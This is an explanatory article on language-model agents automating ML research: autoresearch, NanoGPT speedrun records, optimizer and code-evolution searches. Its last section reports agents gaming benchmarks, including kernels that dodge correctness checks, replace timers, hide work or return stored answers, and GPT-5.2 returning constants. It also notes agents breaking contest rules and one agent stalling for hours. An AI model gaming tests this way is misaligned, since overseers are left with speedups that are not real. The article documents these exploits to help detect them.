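Code search has improved the learning method on small models. In 2026, language model agents edited model designs, optimizers, schedules and training data, and some of their changes let a model reach the same quality with less computation. The gains were mostly a few percent, and much of the work was tuning or combining published ideas. Nobody has publicly confirmed such a gain in a frontier model's pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text.

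### Five-minute experiments

The best-known of these searches is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. The agent edits one file, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and is not allowed to change the data preparation or the evaluator. After each edit, it trains the model for exactly five minutes and measures the validation loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode a byte of unseen text. The agent keeps the edit if the loss falls.

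That allows about 12 experiments an hour. According to Garry's List, the accepted edits accumulate on a single branch of the code's version history. Autoresearch therefore has no population of programs, so strictly speaking it isn't code evolution.

The fixed five-minute limit also mixes the two kinds of gain. An edit can improve the result because the model learns more from each token or because it trains on more tokens in that time.

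Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. That is about one experiment every four minutes, so this version must have differed a little from the public one. The agent worked on a 12-layer model from nanochat, Karpathy's open-source code for training a small chatbot. The real test was whether the changes would also help a 24-layer model.

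nanochat has a leaderboard for this. Contributors try to match GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, in as little time as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The measure of quality is CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records that the agent's changes cut the time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%.

Most of that gain was algorithmic. The new run used 8.7 training tokens per parameter instead of 9.5, which is 8.4% less data. If the number of parameters stayed the same, the time per token fell by only about 2.7%. Despite the shorter training, the model's validation loss was slightly lower than before, and its CORE score averaged 0.2690 over five runs, well above the 0.2565 it had to beat.

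People had set the previous record six days earlier, and they saved more time. They cut it from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, or 27%, mainly by switching to a different collection of web text that a user had recommended. The public version of autoresearch could not have found that improvement because it isn't allowed to change the data.

A second round of autoresearch brought the time down to 1.65 hours, according to Apidog. The agent improved two parts of the model: smear, which mixes information from the previous token into each token, and backout, which subtracts some of what the middle layers have added. Both ideas were already known, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes them in its account of a similar contest in 2025.

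### Tuning and bug fixes

Blockchain News, relaying Karpathy's post, lists several changes from the first round. One fixed an omission in attention, where the model compares each token's query, a list of numbers, with the keys of other tokens and draws most on the closest matches. nanochat scales queries and keys to a standard size, which limits how much the match scores can differ and so how sharply attention can focus. The agent added a multiplier for the scores, which nanochat had lacked. For example, two tokens with scores of 1 and 0 get 73% and 27% of the attention, but multiplying the scores by 3 first changes the split to 95% and 5%.

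The agent also corrected the AdamW settings that control how quickly the optimizer discounts old gradients, and it added regularization to a set of parameters that had none. These changes are close to bug fixes, since an expert reading the code might have called the old version a mistake. The rest was tuning. The agent widened the windows that limit how many earlier tokens some layers can use and adjusted the weight decay schedule and the initial parameters, but none of its changes was a new method.

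Bug fixes can be hard to distinguish from tuning. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent had five minutes to train an image classifier. It worked out that the run would end after 60 to 100 passes through the data, but the learning rate was set to decline over 200, so training always stopped with the rate still high. Changing that one number to 100 raised accuracy from 65.75% to 79.86%.

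Li and colleagues' agent keeps a file of lessons on what worked, what failed and what to try next. On a small language model, it lowered the loss from 0.998 to 0.976 bits per byte. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached 0.974 with the standard autoresearch instructions. Each figure is an average of three runs with a spread of 0.008 to 0.010, so the lessons made no measurable difference to the loss on this task. However, the agent that wrote them used far fewer tokens than Claude Code.

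One of its discoveries points to a weakness in testing edits one at a time. The agent halved the batch size, which helped only because it also lowered the learning rate from 0.04 to 0.027 and adjusted the schedule. With the old settings, the smaller batch would have been worse than the original, and a search that changed only the batch size would have rejected it. (The new rate was hardly a surprise. A common rule of thumb divides the rate by the square root of 2 when the batch is halved, which gives 0.028.)

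### Records on the NanoGPT speedrun

Smear and backout came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to write the code that most quickly trains a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed validation loss on eight H100s. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, those records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

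Agents used to be bad at this. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, recall a 2025 benchmark in which leading agents struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements, even with detailed hints. But by March 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a person:

| Record | Agent | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Communication between GPUs, and how the model weights its skip connections |
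| 60 | Locus | A fused kernel for calculating the loss |
| 69 | Aster | How kernels access memory |
| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and short texts early in training |

Two of these are purely systems gains, and only Station's clearly changes the learning method. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for attention window size, a bug people had missed for months.

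METR rated every record by how original its idea was, from shallow (tuning a setting or adopting a library) to breakthrough. It rated none of the four records involving agents higher than moderate. Recent human records have similar ratings, though, and four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. It is also unknown how many failed attempts preceded each record, or how much the human partners guided the agents.

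Shallow ideas also matter. By METR's count, shallow and moderate contributions together account for a 21-fold speedup out of a total of 31-fold, and deep ideas and breakthroughs for a further factor of only about 1.5.

In July, METR (2026) reported on six of its own long runs with general-purpose models. The agents started from record 78, which takes 85.56 seconds, so a 1% improvement saves less than a second. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but when METR retested their final code, it was no faster than the original. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains.

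METR also compared the agents with people on cost. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggest that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or very roughly $2,500. The agents were at least as cost-effective as people only up to a budget of $3,000 at most, by which point they had gained about 1.2%. The agents had no human help, and METR considers its set-up inefficient, but it doubts that a cheaper one would raise the best speedup much.

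Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench* reports that Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), Claude Code and autoresearch recovered 9.3% of the human progress, mostly through tuning.

Agents can therefore improve on code that experts have worked on for two years, but so far only by small amounts. Some systems may be further along. In June, CLS (2026) announced in *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* that a system at the company Recursive had achieved the best results on both nanochat and the speedrun, without special adaptation to either.

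### The search for better optimizers

One track of the speedrun isolates the learning method. The model and the data are fixed, and contributors may change only the optimizer, the schedule, the initial parameters and related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss, so the time each step takes doesn't affect it.

In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a task of this kind to test their system, Arbor. Arbor organizes a search as a tree of hypotheses, with broad directions near the root and specific changes at the tips. A coordinating agent picks which hypotheses to test. Other agents each test one hypothesis in a separate copy of the code, then report the score and what they learned. The coordinator summarizes these lessons closer to the root, so a failure on one branch can influence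 which hypothesis it picks next.

A change becomes part of the main code only if it also helps on held-out random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial parameters and other random choices in a training run. Jin and colleagues gave Arbor, Codex and Claude Code 48 hours each on this task and on autoresearch's:

| | Optimizer task: steps to target loss | Autoresearch task: final loss |
|---|---|---|
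| Starting code | 3,325 | 1.098 |
| Codex | 3,325 | 1.083 |
| Claude Code | 3,287.5 | 1.033 |
| Arbor | 3,237.5 | 1.028 |

Arbor needed 2.6% fewer steps than the starting code, a well-tuned version of Muon. Its lead over Claude Code is less certain than it appears in the table. The final scores are averages over two seeds, and the step counts appear to come in increments of 25, so the lead on the optimizer task is only two increments. Arbor also used the held-out test to decide whether to adopt each change, so it had up to 20 chances to adopt one that scored well by luck.

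With more computing power and access to other people's ideas, agents have gone further. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex and Claude Code worked on the public optimizer track for two weeks, making about 10,000 training runs and using about 14,000 GPU-hours. By May 14, Claude Code had got down to 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry's 2,990, and Codex had got down to 2,950.

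Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents' progress, but also when an agent broke the rules or got stuck on one method. Claude Code kept stopping. In the first session, it was idle for about 22 hours because it had concluded that nothing was left to try.

The winning optimizer relied heavily on human work. One of its main components, Contra-Muon, came from a public proposal that Claude Code read only because a restart made it check for new proposals. The most direct evidence on whether the agents could invent a better method, rather than assemble one, comes from a session Prime Intellect ran in which every idea had to pass a novelty check. Neither agent improved on the baseline in that session.

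The agents also made mistakes that an experienced researcher would try to avoid. An optimizer usually needs its own learning rate, but they often tested a new optimizer without adjusting the rate first. This may be why they gave up on an existing method called SOAP in the first session, though both final record versions use it. They also kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When Claude Code finally removed some and retuned the rest, the count fell by about another 20 steps.

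*OPTScientist* comes closer to a new method. Its agents write optimizers in a small special-purpose language, and a compiler rejects invalid ones before any training takes place. The best result, called RS-MR, is a variant of Muon. If m is the running average of past gradients for one matrix of parameters, the update is

u = polar(rownorm(m))

update = s · a · u / α.

The function rownorm scales the matrix's rows to the same size. Muon's central operation, polar, then evens out the update so that no direction in the matrix dominates. The number α damps large updates. The factors s and a range from 0 to 1 and vary between blocks of the matrix. A block gets a larger update if its running average has tended to agree with its gradients (s) and if the proposed update agrees with the current gradient (a).

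On a nanochat model with 1.1 billion parameters, RS-MR reached 0.798 bits per byte after 3,000 steps, a 0.57% improvement over Muon's 0.803. It used 0.39% more optimizer memory than Muon. In the same test, Muon, which people designed, had a lead over AdamW about 20 times as large as RS-MR's lead over Muon. Lion, the evolved optimizer from 2023, did worse than AdamW.

The 0.57% is tentative because the main comparison gives one score per optimizer, with no spread over repeated runs, and the researchers chose RS-MR from among their candidates partly because it did well in this same test. Training was also short. The model saw about 5.8 tokens for each parameter outside its embeddings, roughly half of what nanochat's developers consider optimal, and an early lead can shrink with more training. RS-MR's ingredients are also familiar. Prime Intellect's agents found a public proposal, MuonEq, that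 also normalizes the matrix before Muon's central operation.

### Why this is harder than speeding up a kernel

Timing a kernel again costs almost nothing, but repeating a test of a change to the learning method requires training another model. In most of METR's runs, experiments accounted for 70–90% of the spending, and the language model that proposed them accounted for the rest.

The scores are also noisy. Before the autoresearch changes, Karpathy trained the same nanochat model seven times with identical code. The CORE scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the seven runs failed to match GPT-2. Their standard deviation, σ, was about 0.005. To detect a true difference δ between two versions, so that it is twice its standard error, each version needs about

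n = 8σ²/δ²

runs. For a difference of 0.002, that is more than 50 runs per version, at two hours each on eight GPUs. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs. Validation loss is a much smoother measure than CORE, which is why nearly all these searches use it, but the same arithmetic applies.

A search makes the problem worse because it selects the best scores. If 700 edits all had no effect, the luckiest would still look about three standard deviations better than average. A rule that keeps every apparent improvement will collect some changes that do nothing, even if the agent never exploits a flaw in the evaluator. GPT-5's vanishing progress in METR's test is an example. Speedrun records on the optimizer track have to pass a statistical threshold meant to rule out gains from a lucky seed (Bakouch, 2026, *the era of (auto) research*).

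Stopping training runs early saves money but can make comparisons between them misleading, because most schedules lower the learning rate towards the end and part of the improvement in loss comes only then. Codex sometimes stopped its runs before that point, so it was comparing unfinished models.

Shi and colleagues at Amazon estimate, as a rough illustration, that a single trial in their project, which trained a 30-billion-parameter model, cost about a thousand times as much as one at GPT-2's scale. An agent can repeat a test on a small model until the noise averages out, but on a large model each repeat uses up a trial that could have tested another idea.

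### From small models to large ones

Gains on small models often don't carry over to larger ones. nanochat's original batch size of about 500,000 tokens suited a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. In the search that produced Lion, many candidates lost their advantage on larger models. nanochat accepts only changes that should work across its whole range of model sizes, which rules out some that help at only one size.

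The autoresearch result is valuable mainly because it passed such a test. The 24-layer model has about 1.4 billion parameters, according to *nanochat-jax*, a version of the code for TPUs. It appears to be the largest language model on which anyone has publicly confirmed a pretraining gain from an agent's search over the learning method. It is still tiny compared with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which took about 200,000 times as many operations to train. Judging by the log of an earlier run, the 24-layer model took about 3 × 10¹⁹. AI companies may have confirmed gains on larger models without publishing them.

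A method discovered on a small model can later be used to train frontier models. Muon first appeared in the NanoGPT speedrun, where it set the third record, and the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. But people invented Muon, and none of the agents' discoveries has yet moved from small models to frontier ones.

The largest confirmed gain of any kind is in post-training, the shorter phase that adapts a pretrained model to particular tasks. Shi and colleagues' system worked on Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public logic-puzzle contest. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same human-checked training code. One reran the baseline to measure the noise, and seven each tried a different kind of change to the data or the training recipe. Another agent then read all the results and rewrote the search instructions for the next round.

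An earlier design resembled a human research team, with specialized agents building on one another's unfinished work. It failed because accidental differences piled up along with the intended ones, so the results were no longer comparable.

| Round | Internal test score | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

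In round 3, the agents raised the internal score sharply, mostly by training on the equation puzzles, which had looked like the model's weak point, but the contest score barely moved. When they reduced the share of equation puzzles in the training data, the internal score on those puzzles fell, but the contest score did not. The system then stopped aiming for a higher internal score. It rebalanced the types of puzzle and changed how it chose among saved versions of the model, and the contest score rose slightly while the internal score fell.

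The system's final score of 0.86 ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on June 1, 2026, just behind the best human entry at 0.87. The score isn't a fully independent test because the system read the leaderboard after every round. The last few gains of 0.01 could be partly noise, but noise is a less likely explanation for the rise from 0.80 to 0.86. Shi and colleagues have since run the same system on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion parameters. Those runs finished, but they don't establish a gain because there is no human result to compare them with.

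## How much of the gain is due to evolution?

A good result from a code search can come from four sources. The language model may have learned a good solution in training. The evolutionary part of the search, which is the pool of programs and the rules for choosing parents from it, may lead the model to write programs it otherwise would not. The people who set up the search also shape the result by choosing the evaluator and deciding which programs the search can reach. Finally, a search that makes thousands of attempts will sometimes find a good program by chance.

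In the published comparisons, most of the gain came from the model and the set-up. Letting the model build on earlier attempts also helps on hard problems, but elaborate rules for choosing those attempts have rarely beaten simple ones.

### AlphaEvolve with parts removed

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve by removing one part at a time on two mathematical tasks. One was the search for ways to multiply small matrices. The other was the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. (AlphaEvolve had raised the best known answer in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.)

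| Part removed | What the reduced version did | Matrix task | Kissing numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Showed the model the same initial program every time | Tested | Tested |
| Context | Left background on the problem out of the prompt | Tested | Tested |
| Evolving prompts | Stopped rewriting its own instructions | Tested | Not tested |
| Full-file edits | Changed only the loss function | Tested | Not tested |
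| Stronger model | Used a single small model | Tested | Not tested |

They ran each version three times and report that every part made a significant difference. They show the results only as curves and don't quantify any part's contribution.

Neither task was a kernel or a training run. The version without evolution also lacks both the rules for choosing parents and access to earlier successes, so the test doesn't show whether AlphaEvolve needs its grid and islands or whether a plain list of good programs would work as well.

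### When building on partial successes pays

Without evolution, a search is just repeated sampling. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. When attempts take little compute, repetition alone can make a rare success likely.

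Now suppose that success is rare because a good program needs three separate improvements, each with a one-in-ten chance of appearing in any attempt. (These figures are invented.) The chance of getting all three in one attempt is still one in 1,000. But a search that keeps each improvement and then looks for the next needs only 30 attempts on average, and it finds all three within 100 attempts 99.8% of the time.

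Evolution helps only if the evaluator gives credit for partial success. If a program with one or two of the improvements scores no better than the original, the search has no basis for choosing which programs to keep. The advantage also disappears when the model often gets everything right at once. If each attempt has a 20% chance of doing so, at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed about 99% of the time.

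When a search builds on earlier programs, an early improvement can lead to a dead end. Suppose half of all searches adopt a first improvement that rules out the other two. A single search of 100 attempts then succeeds 50% of the time. Splitting the attempts into two searches of 50 raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 69%, and four searches of 25 raise it to 65%. The best split depends on how common dead ends are and how many steps a solution takes, which nobody knows in advance.

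### Simple searches at equal cost

The most direct test is in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), which compares existing systems with two very simple methods. The first asks the model for a program many times and keeps the best one. The second works in generations, and each new prompt includes a few programs chosen at random from those in the previous generation that ran without errors. Neither method favors high-scoring programs when prompting the model for new ones.

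| Task | Budget | Rival system | Independent samples | Samples in generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems | $20 in model fees per problem | ShinkaEvolve | Matched or beat it on 4 | Matched or beat it on 6 |
| Ten programming contests | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | Beat it on 8 | Beat it on 8 |
| Ten machine learning competitions | 24 hours on one GPU | AIDE | Beat it on 2 | Beat it on 6 |

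On the mathematical problems, $20 paid for 500 to 800 ShinkaEvolve candidates. The simple methods finished in one to three hours, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because more of their work could run in parallel.

Two of the three researchers have worked at Sakana AI, which makes ShinkaEvolve, so the criticism does not come from a competitor. They also changed some of ShinkaEvolve's settings to improve its results, because it did worse than the simple methods with its default settings.

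Of these tasks, the machine learning competitions are the most similar to training code, because the programs have to train a model on the competition's data. Independent samples did worse than AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, in eight of ten cases. The first drafts almost never ran, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a step in which the model repairs its own errors. Feedback and earlier examples clearly help here. Choosing the examples by score was apparently unnecessary, since the method that picks them at random did about as well as AIDE.

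The study's two main weaknesses are that it includes only one ShinkaEvolve run for each mathematical problem and that its budgets are small. On kissing numbers in 11 dimensions, the best of the three methods reached 438, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, but its set-up was also different. For many of the mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues gave each new program the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it, so progress could accumulate in the construction as well as in the code. Programs from the simple methods had at most five minutes and were not given an earlier construction to improve.

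Larger budgets may not change this, though. Gideoni and colleagues point to later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple search competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical statements. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also argues for simplicity. Its method changes only the program, and training the language model further during the search was an unnecessary complication.

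### What people bring to the search

On one of the nine problems, changing the formulation improved the result about 20 times as much as searching within the old one. The problem is to find a function that makes a certain quantity as small as possible. The best published value was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could choose from a larger class of functions. With the same $20, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482.

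Gains from hints in the prompt can also be mistaken for gains from efficient search. ShinkaEvolve set its record on the circle-packing problem with a prompt that suggests mixed arrangements and names a suitable optimization library. It matched its published result in three of three runs with that prompt, and in one of three without the hints. The same prompt made the simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because its writers had designed it to address ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

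The evaluator can matter more than the search when scores are noisy. In another experiment, the candidates were procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with a small language model. The winning procedures from all the searches lost more than 10 points of accuracy on new questions, whereas a hand-written majority vote over several answers lost only about 5. Much of the winners' apparent advantage had been luck in the scoring. When Gideoni and colleagues tested promising candidates more often before choosing, independent sampling found a procedure about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

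### Many short searches or a few long ones

Researchers usually compare systems using a single run of each, which can lead them to pick the wrong winner. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations and the same language model in every run.

On one task, planning data broadcasts with low transfer costs, a system called EvoX had the worst expected score of the three systems from a single run. It had the best expected score when each system was judged by the best of 40 runs. EvoX's expected score rose by 53% between the two measures, while that of AdaEvolve, the leader after one run, rose by only 6%. A team that ran each system once would probably have chosen AdaEvolve, even if it had the budget for 40 runs.

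The best way to divide a budget varied just as much. With about 800 candidates on a server-scheduling task, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. Oved and colleagues found no way to predict the best split without trying many. Their results also make it harder to rank ShinkaEvolve firmly against the simple methods, since its single runs may have been lucky or unlucky.

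### Which edits raise the score

Pelleriti and colleagues collected recorded runs of evolutionary systems. A language model sorted more than 10,000 edits from these runs into nine types. The most common was tuning, which changes numbers in the program but not its structure.

Other types of edit were more likely to help. Edits that made the code more efficient had 1.61 times the usual odds of raising the score, and edits that changed the program's overall design had 1.55 times. Edits that added an outside library had 3.58 times the usual odds, but this figure is the least reliable because it is based on 104 edits and the model's labels for this type did not match a human's well. It is consistent with OpenEvolve's circle-packing run, whose final program called a standard numerical optimizer.

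Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of the progress on mathematical problems came from tuning. They took programs from the middle of runs, had a language model identify the adjustable numbers, and let a conventional tuner try 24 settings. Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the entire run. On one geometry problem, 100 iterations of evolution reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program from the same run reached 0.886.

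So the later part of these searches mostly did work that a tuner can do in 24 tests. The tuner still had to start from a program with the right structure, which the earlier part had found.

In a third experiment, the model received 36 prompts that had each led to a new best program during a run, and it answered each one ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score. Much of a breakthrough therefore comes from what the prompt contains, and the rest depends on which reply the model happens to give.

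### Which models search well

Language models differ in how well they build on the solutions they are given. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including route planning and bin packing. Models that did well without a search usually did well with one, but some that started with nearly equal scores ended far apart.

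The better searchers made frequent small improvements and stayed close to programs that already worked. How often a run beat its own previous best explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as the model's initial ability did. This is partly circular, because a run that improves often will usually finish higher.

A second experiment avoids some of this problem. Zhang and colleagues replaced a share of the proposals with proposals from another model, which performed about as well without a search but was worse at refining existing solutions. As the share grew, results on route planning and bin packing got steadily worse. But Georgiev and colleagues had found that adding a weaker model sometimes helped AlphaEvolve, so the effect probably depends on the models.

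Proposals that differed more from earlier ones did not lead to better final results. This weakens the case for systems with many rules to encourage variety. However, most of the models tested were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Giving the model a way to learn between attempts seems to help more. Peng and colleagues compared versions of their system with and without the agents' private experiments, and kept the islands and grid in both. On 12 problems that required finding the equation behind a set of data, the version with experiments recovered the right structure in 11 (against 6 without them) and cost about half as much ($6.54 against $12.12). However, they ran each version only once per problem. They also cite Vesper, a system that got better results from a fixed amount of model output by generating fewer candidates with more reasoning for each.

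### Kernels and training scripts

For kernels, the model's existing knowledge seems to matter most. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's widely used programming language, and in a much rarer language that the TVM compiler uses. Over several rounds of feedback, the share of working kernels generally rose in CUDA but fell in the rarer language.

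The models also did worse when the matrices were unusually small. Telling them the sizes made no measurable difference, and they kept using generic settings. At these sizes, TVM's conventional tuner beat the language model agent on about 70% of kernels. However, the agents had only five or six attempts per kernel, far fewer than an evolutionary search would make.

More attempts can help a kernel search either as independent samples or as successive revisions. *LLM4LLM* (2026) gives an example of each, using GPT-5.4. For one kernel, the best of ten independent samples fused all the operations into one, while a chain of ten revisions ended with a version that left the matrix multiplication separate. For another, the best independent sample was correct but slower than the standard code, while the chain started with a wrong answer, repaired it and ended with a faster kernel.

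For machine learning code, the evidence on keeping a pool of versions is mixed. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) tested an agent on four tasks, including fine-tuning a small language model and training an image classifier. Always continuing from the best version so far worked as well as running parallel searches or occasionally accepting a worse version, and both alternatives needed two to three times as many evaluations.

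In *GEAR*, Jeddi, Le and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on the autoresearch task, where the standard agent also follows a single line of edits. They kept several good versions of the training script, including one that used little memory and one that took a different approach, and regularly had the agent move an idea from one version to another. After 100 five-minute experiments, all three variants of their system had reached a lower loss than the standard agent, which had stopped improving early. They appear to have run each variant only once.

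*Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a similar stall. In one example, the standard autoresearch agent lowered the loss from 1.007 to 0.977 bits per byte but stopped improving after about 255 runs, while another search method reached 0.934. The gap between the two methods is several times the spread of about 0.01 that Li and colleagues saw between repeated runs of such agents. How a search uses its past results can therefore matter a great deal on training scripts, especially in long searches, but it isn't clear that a pool of programs is the best way to use them.

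The evidence favors the human-designed formulation as the main source of the gain for mathematical constructions, and the model's knowledge for kernels on familiar hardware. A conventional tuner competes well with evolution when the task is mainly choosing numbers. The case for evolution is strongest when experiments are informative, a solution takes many steps, and a single sequence of edits tends to get stuck. Training scripts fit that description better than most kernels do.

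Nobody has published the corresponding test for the Gemini kernel, in which repeated sampling would get the same evaluator and number of timings as evolution. The task suits a search that builds on partial successes, because a tiling rule can improve on a few matrix shapes at a time, and each improvement shortens the total running time. But any search that keeps its best program could build on these gradual improvements. If a simple search had done as well, most of the credit would go to Gemini's knowledge of kernels and to the engineers who supplied real TPUs and realistic shapes for the tests.

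## When is a measured speedup not real?

A code search favors programs that score well. These are usually faster programs, but a program can also score well because of a gap in the test or random variation in the timing. If one candidate in a thousand exploits a gap and appears 50 times as fast as the baseline, it goes to the top of the pool and the search builds on it.

Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* defines it as improving an easily measured stand-in for the goal without improving the goal. It doesn't require intent to cheat. Georgiev and colleagues saw it in their mathematical work with AlphaEvolve. Some of their problems call for a function that is positive everywhere, but the evaluator can check only a finite number of points. In an invented example, the evaluator checks x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because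 it equals 1 at each of those points, but it equals −1 halfway between them.

Exploits also spread within a search. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), agents had 40 attempts at each of 59 kernel tasks. Once one attempt had exploited the test, later attempts tended to reuse the exploit.

Training scripts are vulnerable too. METR reported unusually high rates of reward hacking on RE-Bench, its set of research engineering tasks, especially by OpenAI's o3. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes an attempt to repeat the finding on the most easily exploited task, which was to make a fine-tuning script run faster.

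### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

The best-known false speedups came from Sakana AI, the company that later made ShinkaEvolve. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) presented an evolutionary search that replaces code written in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, with CUDA kernels. On 186 of the 250 such tasks in KernelBench, the system found a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's, with a median speedup of 1.52. A few kernels appeared to be 50 or more times as fast, and the company advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times.

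The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they bypassed the correctness check. Sakana confirmed the problem within four days of the paper's date. In a statement quoted in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said that evolutionary search with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code.

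Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a common exploit that produces a false speedup. The evaluator first runs the PyTorch code to get the right answer, then runs the candidate kernel. If the candidate's output lands in the memory that held the right answer, a kernel that does nothing can pass the correctness check and record an extremely fast time.

According to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia interview, Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said that the system had "cheated" and that the real gains would be closer to 10% to 100%. A gain of 100% is a twofold speedup, so the paper's median speedup was within the corrected range, but its largest speedups were far above it.

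Seven months later the company published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of their search on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they removed the flawed tasks, the average fell to 1.49 times.

They reported flaws in 19 of the 100 single-operation tasks and in more than 65 of the 100 tasks that combine several operations. In some, the output was nearly the same whatever the input, so a kernel could pass by returning a constant. In others, all the correct values were so close to zero that the check could hardly separate errors from rounding.

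The most common flaw was wasteful PyTorch code. One example is multiplication by a diagonal matrix, where the original paper reported one of its 50-fold speedups. This operation only has to scale each row by one number. Code that treats an n × n diagonal matrix as a full one does about n times as much arithmetic, nearly all of it with zeros. A kernel that skips the zeros is much faster than this code, but any competent rewrite would be too.

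The new benchmark tests each kernel with several input configurations and starting states. It also covers backward passes, which training needs. The best forward kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's, but the gains on backward passes were smaller.

Many of the fastest kernels that Sakana released in 2025 failed a later review. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* used a language model to inspect the kernels for 59 tasks, starting with the fastest for each, and reject any that exploited the test or only called PyTorch's own routines. The model went through 450 kernels to find an acceptable one for 52 of the tasks, and those 52 kernels had an average speedup of 1.13x.

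### Kernels that skip the work

Newer models still do this. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe the Nvidia benchmark on which CompoundingKernel later took the lead. They had agents write fast kernels to serve as its baselines, and their checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5%. Four exploits account for most of them:

| Exploit | How it works | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
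| Lower precision | The kernel computes with 16-bit numbers and converts the result to 32 bits | 6.4% |
| Altered timer | The code replaces the function that reports the elapsed time | 3.3% |
| Hidden work | The computation runs in a queue that the timer does not cover | 2.5% |
| Stored answer | The code saves the result during the correctness check and returns it during timing | 1.6% |

Lower precision is a borderline case. Neural networks often tolerate it, and Lin and colleagues allow it if the results stay within tight limits. The other three are clearly false gains.

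Some exploits look like ordinary bugs. Nvidia's GPUs can record a series of operations and replay it, which saves the time of launching each one. One submission ran its kernel outside the recording, so the first pass computed the right answer and passed the check, but the replays that the benchmark timed did no work.

False gains can make up a large part of an average speedup. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents*, one set-up with GPT-5.2 had an average speedup of 5.34× before filtering and 2.85× after. Most of the difference came from exploits, but the filtering also excluded some valid kernels that only called existing libraries.

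The stronger model, GPT-5.2, also exploited the tests in ways that weaker ones rarely did. Reviewers flagged more than 100 attempts in each GPT-5.2 set-up for returning a constant or stored result, and getting such a result past the check takes some skill.

Telling the model not to cheat did not reliably reduce cheating. With GPT-5-mini, an explicit instruction reduced the number of exploits in two set-ups but increased it in two others, in one case from 50 to 95.

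A better defense is to calculate how fast an honest kernel could possibly be. It has to do a certain amount of arithmetic and move a certain amount of data, so its running time is at least

max(operations ÷ peak computing speed, bytes ÷ peak memory speed).

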